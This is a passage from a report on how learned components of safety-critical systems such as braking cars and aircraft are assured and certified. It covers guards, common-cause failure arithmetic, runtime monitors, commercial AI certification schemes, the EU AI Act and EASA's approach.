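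A certificate justifies more confidence when the certifier is more likely to catch a flawed safety case. Suppose 30% of the cases that developers submit have a serious flaw, and the certifier never rejects a sound one. If the certifier catches 80% of the flawed cases, about 8% of the certified cases are flawed. If it catches only 20%, about 26% are flawed, which is only slightly better than the 30% among all submitted cases. Regulators could estimate a certifier's detection rate by planting flaws in safety cases and counting how many it finds.

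To find such flaws, a certifier needs people who understand both the machine learning and how the system is used, access to the data and test results, and the freedom to refuse certification. Buyers also need to see the operational design domain and the residual doubts, because a certifier may have accepted a doubt about the car's performance at dusk on the assumption that the car would rarely drive then.

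## Can a system be assured when its learned component cannot be?

When engineers cannot show that a learned component is reliable enough, they can add other parts to the system that catch its errors.

### Safe AI or safe use of AI

In their 2024 report, revised in June 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby describe a dependability perspective, in which engineers treat the learned component as untrusted and surround it with simpler systems that they understand much better. Under the trustworthiness perspective, engineers instead seek assurance of the learned component itself, through better data, testing, proofs and explanations. Bloomfield and Rushby's later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), presents the choice as one between "safe use of AI" and "safe AI".

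The main reason for the dependability perspective is that nobody understands large neural networks well enough to provide high assurance for them. Their error rates are also far too high. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) compares these rates with the strictest Safety Integrity Level, which allows one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. Typical classification models misclassified between one input in 1,000 and one in ten, even after developers had taken many of the usual precautions.

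Supporters of the trustworthiness perspective can reply that, for some functions, there is no simpler way to check the learned component's output. If an ordinary program could tell that the detector had missed a pedestrian, engineers would use that program to find pedestrians. A more reliable component also leaves fewer errors for the surrounding safeguards to catch.

Bloomfield and Rushby place systems on a spectrum according to how much of the work AI does. The spectrum runs from a car that uses AI only for perception, with conventional engineering around it, to an assistant that is little more than a large language model. The assistant's correct output is hard to specify, and checking it will probably require more AI. They consider it intractable to make such models trustworthy from within, because the models have huge numbers of individually rare defects. That is a good reason not to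 rely on training alone, but training can still make errors less frequent, which matters a great deal when a guard misses some of them.

### Guards and fallbacks

A guard checks or limits a component's output while the system runs. If the check fails, the system switches to a fallback, an action that should be safe whatever the component has computed. Nuclear plants have long worked this way. A complex control system keeps the reactor running, and a separate, simpler protection system shuts it down if measurements such as temperature or pressure go outside set limits. The protection system has few inputs and one function, so engineers can examine it much more thoroughly than the control system.

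A guard for the braking car could compare the distance to the nearest obstacle with the distance the car needs to stop. At 50 km/h, with a half-second delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 21 metres. The guard's program would be short enough to prove correct, provided something else supplied the distance to the obstacle.

Removing a hazard is better still. Adler and Klaes describe the order of precedence in machinery safety, which is to design the hazard out, then add protection, then warn the user. A robot arm with a weak motor cannot hit anyone hard, even if no software detects the person. But the arm is also slow when nobody is near. A faster arm with a guard that slows it only near people avoids this problem, but the guard has to detect people. Similarly, an emergency stop is simple but interrupts the work, whereas an evasive manoeuvre requires predicting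 where everyone will move.

A guard also has to check more than accuracy. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, give the example of a lane-keeping system that accurately measures the car's distance from lane markings that no longer apply, so the car drifts into the next lane. A second accurate measurement of the same markings would only confirm the first. A guard that monitored the gap to neighbouring vehicles might catch the error.

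### The arithmetic of independence

Engineers can also use diverse redundancy, in which two components do the same job in different ways, for example with a camera and a radar. Such layers help because their miss rates multiply if they fail independently, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains for computer security. A detector that misses one person in 1,000 and a guard that misses one in 100 of those would together leave one person in 100,000 unprotected.

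Now suppose that a fifth of the detector's misses have a cause that also defeats the guard, such as low sun shining into both cameras. If the detector's miss rate is m, the guard misses a share g of the other cases, and c is the share with a common cause, the combined rate is

m × (c + (1 − c) × g) = 0.001 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0002

That is about two people in 10,000, or 21 times as many as before. The next table shows what would reduce it.

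| Case | Detector's miss rate | Guard's miss rate without a common cause | Misses with a common cause | People missed by both, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | None | 1 |
| Common causes | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 20% | 20.8 |
| Guard ten times better | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 20.1 |
| Detector ten times better | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 20% | 2.1 |
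| Fewer common causes | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1% | 2.0 |

Improving the guard in the cases it already handles well achieves almost nothing. Improving the detector helps tenfold if the share of common causes stays the same, which is a strong argument for working on the learned component as well.

Common causes of failure are a problem even for ordinary software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a well-known experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared programs written independently from one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same difficult places. Neural networks may also share training data and designs. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) concludes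 that such networks cannot be assumed to be independent, even when they use different sources of data. Its experiments do not directly cover sensors as different as cameras and radar, which should have fewer causes of failure in common.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that independence cannot be validated to the level that a critical system needs. Under the zero-failure formula, to support the claim that the guard misses at most 1% of the people the detector misses, a tester must show that the guard catches 299 such people without a miss. If the detector misses one person per 1,000 encounters, finding 299 takes about 299,000 encounters. Testing the whole system directly for a failure rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000, so testing the guard separately saves almost no encounters. Testers could collect detector misses faster by looking for difficult scenes, but those misses might have different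 causes from the ones in service.

If the guard is very simple, the assessor may not have to show that it and the detector fail on different occasions. Suppose proof and review justify 99% confidence that the guard has no faults, and learning that it was faulty would not change our estimate of the detector's miss rate. The probability that both miss the next person is then at most 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, even if a faulty guard would fail in every case where the detector does. But the 99% confidence must also cover the guard's sensors, and nobody could justify such confidence in a guard that contains a neural network.

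### Monitoring the domain and the inputs

Some guards check whether the component is in a situation it can handle. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, separate three kinds of monitor and build one of each for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

- A domain monitor checks the stated operating conditions. It uses the aircraft's position and attitude, for instance that it is within three nautical miles of the runway and rolling by no more than 10 degrees.
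- An out-of-distribution monitor, like SMIRK's, looks for unfamiliar images. This one measures brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, and rejects images with extreme values.
- A model-scope monitor looks for signs that the network is making an error. It compares numbers inside the network with those recorded during correct detections.

The domain monitor consists of explicit rules, so engineers can verify and certify it in the usual way. But it checks only what its sensors measure. The stated domain excludes fog, but the dataset has no record of the weather, so this monitor would let a foggy image through. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 images originally in the training data (64%) lay inside the domain's landing limits, and Dario and colleagues removed the rest.

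Monitors for unfamiliar images are much less reliable. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 655 photographs of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The original annotators had mistakenly assigned each photograph to one of those classes; for example, they had labelled a small striped fish as an electric ray. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, every combination of model and monitor also accepted more than half of the unfamiliar ones.

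These images are unusually hard, so the figure does not estimate performance on the road. But results on older test sets also vary widely with the choice of images. For one strong classifier, the best detector accepted 1.2% of the unfamiliar images in a set of plants and 48.2% in the hardest of the older sets, and a supplier could honestly quote either figure. When Rozumnyi and colleagues gave the models the names of the unfamiliar things in advance, the best model accepted only 6%. The models could mostly tell the images apart when given a list of what might appear, but nobody has a complete list for a public road.

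A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images would also be useless in a car that braked at every alarm, because it rejects one familiar image in 20. At ten frames a second, that means a false alarm every two seconds on average. Raising the threshold to accept 99% of familiar images lets more unfamiliar ones through. At that level, *ICONIC-444* (2026) found that most detectors wrongly accepted over 30% of the unfamiliar images even in its easy categories. Detectors also struggle with data other than images. In *MOOD* (2026), a test on predicting the properties of materials, every detector that had not learned from labelled errors typically performed close to chance.

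An image's unfamiliarity is also a poor predictor of whether a detector has missed a person in it. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested monitors on a YOLO detector that found 64.3% of the people in a varied set of photographs. It scored the monitors by AUROC, the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen image with a missed person as more suspicious than one without. Guessing gives 50%. Three standard monitors for unfamiliar inputs scored between 52% and 55%, because the YOLO detector often misses people in ordinary scenes.

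Zimmermann and colleagues then trained a monitor specifically to predict missed people. It compares the detector's internal values with those of a second, general-purpose vision network, and scored 92.9%. When the monitor was set to reject about 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone, it raised the share of people found in the accepted images to 84.5%. This is a large improvement, but the detector still missed almost one person in six in the images the monitor accepted.

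The monitor helped less when the images changed. In rain, snow and fog, it raised the share of people found only from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six kinds of unfamiliar image, including cartoons and sketches, it raised the average from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for unfamiliar images too, which its own results contradict. For the braking car, a monitor like this is useful extra protection, but its results are far too weak to justify the guard's miss rate of one in 100.

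### When the guard needs machine learning too

A reactor's protection system can read a thermometer, but the car's guard has to locate people and vehicles, which is the task that called for machine learning in the first place. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this difficulty affects many systems that act in the physical world, and conclude that such systems need both perspectives.

Their answer is to separate the part of the system that builds a model of the world, with the positions and speeds of the things around the car, from the part that decides what to do. If the model is accurate, a conventional guard can check the decision with calculations like the one for stopping distance. The perception must still be trusted, and they look for ways to reduce how much trust it needs through diversity, several layers of defence, explanations and what they call micro-ODDs.

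A micro-ODD is a small part of the operational design domain, such as a dry motorway in daylight with light traffic. The system continuously checks which part it is in. Engineers can measure perception errors separately in each part and set a lower speed where errors are frequent, though more parts require more tests. A clock, a map and a rain sensor can identify some of the conditions without machine learning, but recognising a crowd leaving a stadium would require the cameras.

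Bloomfield and Rushby want AI-based checkers to be different from the systems they monitor and demonstrably more reliable. A network that was better at finding pedestrians ought to be the main detector, so the case for a separate checker has to rest on its task being easier. The checker need not distinguish a pedestrian from a cyclist if it can establish from lidar, which measures distances with laser light, that something solid is in the way.

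A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, which they discuss, shows why this could matter. An Uber test car's software repeatedly changed its classification of a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it did not predict she would enter the car's path. A guard that ignored the classification and tracked a moving object could have braked earlier. The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic braking, but Uber had disabled it while its software was driving.

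An obstacle guard will sometimes stop for steam or a plastic bag, and it may miss a person about to step out from behind a van. It therefore reduces the perception problem without removing it. The size of the reduction depends on the share of failures that have a cause common to the guard and the learned component. The evidence for that share will usually be an argument about the sensors and the training data, supported by tests too short to confirm it.

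### What the certificate would cover

Under the dependability perspective, the certificate covers the system in its stated setting. The detector would have to meet only a modest requirement, such as missing at most one person in 1,000, which testing can support. The strictest evidence would be needed for the guard, the fallback and the expectation of few common causes of failure. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise urge regulators to assess the deployed system and its application, and to encourage or require external monitoring and fail-safe mechanisms in high-risk uses.

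A company that sells only the detector could still make a guarantee that a third party can check. Adler and Klaes propose modular assurance cases, in which a supplier guarantees a property under stated assumptions and the buyer shows that those assumptions hold. In their example, an infrared camera detects workers by their body heat, so the guarantee may hold only if the factory restricts what they wear. A certificate for such a component could be accurate and useful, but it would not certify that the factory is safe.

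### Where no safe fallback exists

A guard can protect people only if the system has something safe to switch to. A warehouse robot can usually stop, but a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and pulling over can be dangerous too. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a case from San Francisco in October 2023, when a vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over is a sensible fallback after many collisions, but choosing a safe fallback here also depended on perception, and the car did not recognise that she was underneath it.

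An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so if a monitor rejects the runway images, the crew can break off the landing and try again only while they have enough fuel. A person can serve as a fallback only if they have time to understand the situation and act, so a driver cannot serve as one in the last second before a collision.

Detecting an error does not prevent harm if the system has no safe action left to take. The system then needs a second component that can finish the task, and the assessor has to ask again what could make both components fail. Without a second component, the learned component must meet the safety target alone. If its failure would be catastrophic, testing cannot come close to showing that it meets that target, and the only option left is to restrict the system to uses where it can stop safely or another system can take over.

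## What do existing AI certificates attest?

Companies can already buy certificates and independent assessments for the AI they sell, but certifiers differ widely in what they examine. Some test the finished system on new data. Others read its documentation or look only at how the company operates.

TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, runs one of the more demanding schemes. It has been developing its audit catalogue since 2019 with the Institute for Machine Learning at Johannes Kepler University Linz. The current version covers secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, 2025).

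### Testing what the system does

The functional requirements rest on the concept of functional trustworthiness. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms proposed it in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), while the AI Act was still a draft. They argue that nobody can work out in advance how a deep network will behave on new inputs, so someone has to measure its behavior in random tests, much as researchers test new drugs. They consider human oversight, logging and protection against attacks important but secondary.

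The measurement requires:

1. a definition of the application domain that is precise enough for testers to draw random samples from it;
2. minimum performance requirements, based on an analysis of the risks;
3. a statistical test of those requirements on independent samples from the domain.

The domain definition has to include technical requirements for the inputs, such as the camera's resolution, and a rule for drawing samples, as well as an ordinary operational design domain such as "urban roads in daylight, below 50 km/h" for the braking car. The developer might pick streets at random from a map and film whoever is there, or pick random moments from customers' ordinary trips. The second rule would probably produce crowded streets more often, so the same detector could have a different miss rate under each rule.

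### Red parts and blue parts

Schweighofer and colleagues illustrate the effect of the sampling rule with a system that checks metal parts for scratches in the paint. The factory paints 20% of the parts red and 80% blue, and the system labels each part faulty or intact. Testers could draw parts at random from production or draw equal numbers of each colour. The table shows the overall accuracy of three possible systems under each rule.

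| | Accuracy on red parts | Accuracy on blue parts | Random sample | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 85% | 20% | 33% | 52.5% |
| System 2 | 5% | 85% | 69% | 45% |
| System 3 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

For System 1, the random sample gives 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 20% = 33%, and the equal sample gives 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 20% = 52.5%.

Suppose the minimum requirement is 50%. With equal numbers, System 1 passes and System 2 fails, but a random sample reverses both results. A buyer would therefore learn very little from a certificate that gave the minimum but left out the sampling rule.

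Schweighofer and colleagues do not prescribe one rule, because each rule serves a different purpose. The random sample estimates how often the system will be right on the production line. The equal sample makes it harder for good results on blue parts to hide bad ones on red parts, but System 1 still passes despite getting four out of five blue parts wrong. If errors on any group are serious, a separate minimum for each group is safer. A minimum of 50% for each colour would reject both System 1 and System 2.

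### How the test works

Testers then check whether the result could be luck. In one of the white paper's examples, the minimum accuracy is 90% and the system gets 94% of the test items right. With 100 items, this is not enough for a pass, because a system with exactly 90% accuracy would do at least as well 11.7% of the time, and the usual limit is 5%. With 200 items, that chance falls to 3.2%, which is low enough.

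When a system has several requirements, the scheme makes each test stricter, since every extra test is another chance of a false pass. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. This is sensible if the certifier reports each result separately, but stricter than necessary if the certificate depends on passing every test. A system that falls short on one requirement has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, so it has at most a 5% chance of passing them all. With two requirements, the correction lowers the limit for each test to 2.5%. A system that got 188 of 200 items right on each would then fail, because a system that fell short could score that well with a probability of up to 3.2%. The supplier would have to pay for more test data, although passing the system without the correction would have kept the risk of a false certificate within 5%.

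The samples also have to be new to the developers. Nessler and colleagues reject an official test set for certification because information about such a commercially valuable set would eventually reach the people training the models. They want testers to draw the samples after training has finished.

Drawing the samples still requires judgement, because two readers may understand the written domain definition differently. Schweighofer and colleagues borrow a solution from product liability law and ask how an "average informed user" would read the definition. A certifier could check how well this works by having two teams draw samples separately and comparing their results.

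The minimum requirements are the weaker part of the scheme. The first thresholds come from the business case and any legal obligations, and the developers then refine them through a risk analysis. For the most critical requirements, the strictness of the statistical test depends on how much remaining risk the developers are willing to accept. That may be reasonable for scratched paint, where the factory pays for the mistakes. For the braking car, pedestrians bear most of the risk, so the developers' willingness to accept it is a poor basis for the limit.

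### What the auditors found

TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors have examined several systems in commercial use. Schweighofer and colleagues list typical mistakes from these audits:

- The developers trained and tested a system only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, but intended it for the whole of Europe.
- They imitated certain operating conditions with image filters instead of recording them, so neither training nor testing included the real conditions.
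- They used a test set too small to support any firm conclusion.
- They examined cases that met their expectations and overlooked those where the model did badly.
- They trusted a model too much because a heatmap showed it concentrating on the centre of the object.
- They never tested the safeguards that check inputs separately from the rest of the system.

Some developers had used machine learning for a task that a few simple rules could have handled.

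Data leakage was another common problem. It occurs when a model is trained with information it would not have in service, which makes the test results look better than they should. Auditors found that some developers had put images from the same video into both the training and the test data. Others had prepared the data using averages calculated over the whole dataset before splitting it.

A well-known medical case shows the effect. The first version of a pneumonia detector used 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, an average of 3.6 per patient. The researchers split the images at random, so the same patients appeared in both the training and validation sets. The model learned to recognise features of individual patients, and its performance dropped when the researchers split the data by patient instead.

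These mistakes are easy to make and hard to detect from a final accuracy figure, which is a good reason to have outsiders examine the data. A buyer would learn even more from the share of applicants that TÜV AUSTRIA rejected.

### What a buyer can conclude

TÜV AUSTRIA says on its product page that the certificate confirms an application's "robustness, safety and suitability" for defined uses. The white paper more cautiously defines certification as a statement that the system conforms to a set of requirements. It also explains that the approach is not part of an accredited scheme and is not the assessment that the AI Act requires. Because this work is not accredited, buyers have to rely on TÜV AUSTRIA's reputation for competence and impartiality.

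The certificate also covers only supervised learning, according to the product page. The catalogue includes basic software security, but Schweighofer and colleagues write that systems with relevant security risks need a separate security certificate.

TÜV AUSTRIA has published only a summary of its catalogue (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025, *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*), so a buyer cannot look up everything the auditors required. If the supplier provides the domain definition, the sampling rule, the minimum requirements and the test results, the buyer can at least judge whether the test resembles the intended use. Few AI certificates make this possible, because few involve such a test.

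### Assessment by questionnaire

The research institute Fraunhofer IAIS published its AI Assessment Catalogue in 2023. Anyone can use this long questionnaire, which covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The assessor first estimates how much harm a failure in each area could do. For the areas that need a closer look, the assessor then sets objectives, chooses criteria for meeting them, records what the developers have done and judges the result.

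Autischer and colleagues applied the catalogue to EmoPy, open-source software that classifies faces as angry, fearful, calm or surprised. An art installation called RIOT used EmoPy to change the course of a film according to the viewer's expression. The assessors studied two of the six areas in detail. They found that reliability could be certified if the testing and documentation were improved, but that fairness would first need much more work because nobody had chosen a measure of fairness or defined the groups to compare. The developers had left the project years earlier, so nobody could fill these gaps, and the assessors had to assume which version of the network the installation had used.

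The attempt also revealed weaknesses in the catalogue. Its questions cover documentation and don't require the assessor to examine the code. This can help a company that wants to keep its code secret, but the result depends on how accurate the documents are. Some questions nearly repeat others, and the catalogue gives little guidance on how to answer them. A catalogue from the national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom is less repetitive, but it seems to require more expertise to use.

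### A second attempt, with testing

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026), the same researchers rebuilt the emotion recogniser to test it and fix the problems they found. The copy of the original network was right about 54% of the time, which they had considered acceptable on paper. Testing showed that its confidence in its answers was only about 27%, close to the 25% that each of the four emotions would get if confidence were divided evenly.

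They then enlarged the network, added images and labelled the faces by sex, race and age group. The new version passed in both areas.

| | Rebuilt original | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Confidence in its answers | 27% | 78.7% |
| Accuracy for people over 70 | Not tested | 45.6% |

The rise in accuracy is a clear improvement, but the rise in confidence is harder to interpret. Autischer and colleagues count it as a gain in reliability, although a network's confidence should ideally match how often it is right. If 78.7% is the average over all the test images, the new network is overconfident by about ten percentage points. In a system that passes doubtful cases to a person, an overconfident network would fail to pass on some that it should.

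The pass for fairness is even more doubtful. The improved version exceeded 68% accuracy in every age group below 70 but reached only 46% for older people, well under the overall minimum of 60%. Autischer and colleagues could not find more training images of older people, who were not the installation's main audience. They add that this problem would have to be solved before the system could be certified for other uses. The pass is defensible for an interactive film, but someone told only that the system had met the fairness criteria would hardly expect such a gap.

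The team acknowledges that it was assessing its own system. An independent assessor might have decided differently, because the catalogue leaves much of the decision to the user.

### Linking objectives to technical methods

Researchers at the Swiss university ZHAW worked with the certification company CertX on certAInty, a scheme that connects written objectives to specific tests. Forster, Schilling and colleagues derived the objectives from 38 laws, standards and guidance documents (*AI Assessment in Practice*). Each objective has one or more means of compliance, which can be a process, a document or a technical method. The researchers identified 95 technical methods and selected 50 for trials.

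| Area | Objectives | Means of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 62 | 65 |
| Reliability | 36 | 105 |
| Transparency | 29 | 53 |
| Security | 5 | 17 |
| General | 5 | 14 |
| Safety | 2 | 6 |

Safety has the fewest objectives of any area, partly because the scheme puts many of the tests relevant to safety under reliability. But a supplier could meet most of the scheme's 139 objectives without making any argument about who might get hurt and how often.

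To meet one objective, the applicant has to choose performance metrics for each task, justify the choice, and define the expected performance on the training, validation and test data. A certifier can check all of this, but the objective does not specify how good the performance has to be, so the required level has to come from another source, as with TÜV AUSTRIA's scheme.

Forster and colleagues tested their workflow on two systems, one that classifies skin lesions and one that detects vehicles on construction sites. They left fairness and data privacy for later, and note that no fairness metric is universally accepted. Assessing human oversight was difficult to automate, because oversight depends on how people behave and has few established technical measures. They expect large language models to need new requirements and methods, since the quality of an answer depends on context and is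 partly subjective. According to ZHAW, CertX already uses the framework.

### Certifying the company

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers AI management systems, meaning an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures for developing or using AI. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, like an ISO 9001 certificate, covers the organisation and not its products, although companies sometimes advertise it beside a product.

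The maker of the braking car could earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate by setting up a procedure for reviewing training data and following it on schedule. The certificate would still be accurate even if the reviewers never thought of wheelchair users.

Such a certificate can still be worth having, because many companies lack even basic procedures. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* cites research by the British Standards Institution (BSI) in which only 28% of business leaders knew what data sources their AI models used. A company that does not know its data sources can hardly check whether the data are suitable.

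BSI already certifies organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. On 14 October 2026 it announced three more services, which concern products:

- For high-risk biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance or recognise emotions, BSI reviews the technical documentation, the provider's quality management and, where applicable, the model and its data. This follows the procedure in the AI Act, but it is only a pilot until an EU state designates BSI to perform the official assessment.
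- For applications built on large language models, BSI tests the finished product, including the customer's own data, prompts and safeguards. It can measure whether answers are correct, consistent with the facts and relevant, and how often they are toxic.
- For other AI products, BSI assesses how well the supplier identifies and controls risks, based on NIST's risk management framework and the ISO/IEC 23894 standard.

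Customers of the language-model service receive an evaluation that lists strengths and areas for improvement, while customers who pass the risk-management assessment receive a technical report, a certificate and the right to a "Mark of Trust". A buyer who wants to know how often a chatbot gives wrong answers should therefore ask for the evaluation rather than the certificate.

### Who assesses a system under the AI Act?

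The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to complete a conformity assessment before putting it on the market. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, a system can count as high-risk either because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or because it serves a purpose listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants. The draft guidelines define safety components broadly. Software that makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently can qualify, even if its maker sees it only as a way to save fuel, because a failure could cause an explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning.

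The type of system determines who carries out the assessment:

| System | Assessor | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics on the Act's list | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied suitable harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | 2 December 2027 |
| Other uses on the list, such as hiring and education | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Products such as lifts, toys and medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own EU law, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

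A notified body is an organisation that an EU state has designated to carry out third-party assessments. For cars, aircraft and trains, the Act instead relies mainly on each sector's own legislation to adopt its requirements.

A provider that assesses its own system checks its quality management, its technical documentation and its plans for monitoring the system after sale. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. ISO/IEC calls this a first-party declaration. Most hiring software gets its CE mark this way, without review by an independent certifier.

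A notified body examines the provider's quality management system and documentation, and can demand access to the data. If the provider's tests are unsatisfactory, the body must carry out adequate tests itself. This requirement is the most valuable part of the procedure for a sceptical buyer.

According to the Act's preamble, notified bodies have a limited role because professional certifiers have little experience with these risks so far. The developers also know their system best. But the emotion recogniser that passed on fairness despite its results for older people shows that a team can easily accept its own reasons for an exception. That team published its figures, so outsiders can disagree. A company that assesses its own hiring software must keep its documentation ready for the authorities but does not have to publish all of it.

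Certifiers are preparing to carry out official assessments. BSI obtained temporary accreditation for biometric systems from the Dutch accreditation council in March (BSI, 2026), and DEKRA announced an accreditation from the same council that month. Their assessments will have legal force only if an EU state also designates them. Neither had announced a designation when Biometric Update reported on BSI's new services in October.

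### The first harmonised standard

The high-risk duties were originally due to begin in August 2026 for the uses on the Act's list and a year later for products. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to leave time for harmonised standards, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. Systems already in service when the duties begin will generally be covered only if their design later changes significantly.

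A harmonised standard turns a general legal requirement into specific instructions. Once the European Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider following it meets the legal requirements it covers. Despite this presumption of conformity, they can find that a particular system breaks the law.

By October 2026 one such standard was available, EN 18286:2026, which describes a quality management system for providers of high-risk AI. Digital Policy Alert records that the Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October.

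The presumption of conformity from EN 18286 covers Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system, but not the accuracy and robustness requirements of Article 15. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) announced in July that the standard provides a presumption of conformity "with the EU AI Act". This claim was too broad, and it was also premature because the citation had not yet taken effect.

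The new standard fills gaps left by ISO/IEC 42001. In a webinar, BSI (2026) compared the requirements of Article 17 with the older standards. It found nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 on reporting serious incidents to the authorities or planning a conformity assessment, and organisations can choose which of its controls to apply. According to *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, from the newsletter adamleonsmith, the Commission's AI Office indicated in 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the Act. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 therefore still has work to do to meet the Act, even on its management system.

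### No official number for accuracy

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and the provider must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider defined beforehand. These are acceptance criteria in this report's sense, but the Act does not set their values. EN 18286 does not set them either, because it covers only quality management.

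In 2023, Nessler and colleagues criticised the draft Act for calling for a huge volume of documentation without defining any testable level of quality. They also considered the phrase "sufficiently representative", which the final Act kept, meaningless for test data unless testers draw the data at random from a well-defined domain after training.

Their criticism of the sampling is convincing, as the painted parts show, but it is less clear that a general law should set the quality level. An accuracy of 68% may be good enough for an art installation but disastrous for automatic braking. A general standard on accuracy could instead require every provider to publish a sampling rule, justify its minimum requirements by the harm that errors would cause, and test on fresh samples whether those requirements are met. Standards for particular products could then set the numerical minimums.

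Committees at the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the remaining standards. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make this work more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The committees' choices will affect people who are unlikely to sit on the committees, such as job applicants and patients. These people can object to a weak accuracy requirement only if they can see it before it becomes the accepted way to comply.

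## What do aviation, road and machinery regulators accept as evidence?

For aircraft and cars, the AI Act relies mainly on each sector's own rules. The authorities that apply those rules have approved safety-critical products for decades, but their procedures are mostly designed for software written by people. Aviation regulators have made the most progress in working out what evidence to require for software whose behaviour comes from training.

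### Levels of authority in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves aircraft designs and equipment for the EU. In a series of concept papers, EASA classifies AI applications by how much authority they have. Issue 2 (March 2024) describes Levels 1 to 3, and an EASA (2026) paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities also lists a Level 0.

| Level | Who decides and acts |
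|---|---|
| 0 | The AI collects or analyses information, with no link to a decision. |
| 1A and 1B | A person decides and acts. The AI supplies information (1A) or helps the person choose (1B). |
| 2A and 2B | The AI can decide and act, but a person oversees everything and can override it. |
| 3A | The AI decides and acts while a person monitors it remotely. |
| 3B | The AI decides and acts without supervision. |

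The braking car would come close to Level 3 on this scale, because no driver can review its decision in the last second before a collision.

The levels do not measure danger. A Level 1 system that only warns the pilot can still contribute to an accident if the pilot relies on it. EASA therefore also uses aviation's ordinary Development Assurance Levels, which run from E to A, and for now it will not accept supervised learning at the two strictest levels, A and B. It allows unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, only at D and E. EASA set these restrictions because experience is limited and there are no accepted ways yet to meet some of the harder objectives.

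This restriction makes it feasible to test whether a system meets the safety target. Under the rules for large aeroplanes, a failure of Level C severity may happen at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the zero-failure formula, showing this takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, or 3,000 hours for each of 100 aircraft, while Level A would take three billion hours in total.

Engineers can often give one part of a system a lower assurance level because an independent part backs it up, but EASA does not allow this for items inside a machine-learning component. A guard can still make the aircraft safer, but it apparently does not reduce the assurance that the learned part needs.

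### What EASA asks for

EASA's 2026 paper groups its demands under four themes:

- AI assurance, including data management: evidence that the system does its job within its declared domain, and that the data suit that job.
- Transparency and explainability: information about the system's purpose, limits and outputs, in enough detail for the situation.
- Human oversight and human factors: a workable role for people, with training, alerts and a way to override the system.
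- Ethics and societal acceptance: fairness, non-discrimination and public confidence.

Most of the measurable requirements come under the first theme. Its core is learning assurance, which extends the usual development process to data and training. Engineers often draw the usual process as a V, with requirements going down the left side and the matching tests coming up the right. EASA draws its version as a W, with extra strokes for preparing the data, training the model, verifying it, converting it to run on the aircraft's computer and verifying it again. EASA developed this process with the Swiss company Daedalean, and AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021) describes how they tried it on a system that spots other aircraft.

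Besides following the W, the applicant has to measure the final model's performance on test data and feed the result into the safety assessment of the whole system. If the detector misses more aircraft than assumed in that assessment, the engineers have to change the detector or the system around it.

### Measuring coverage of the domain

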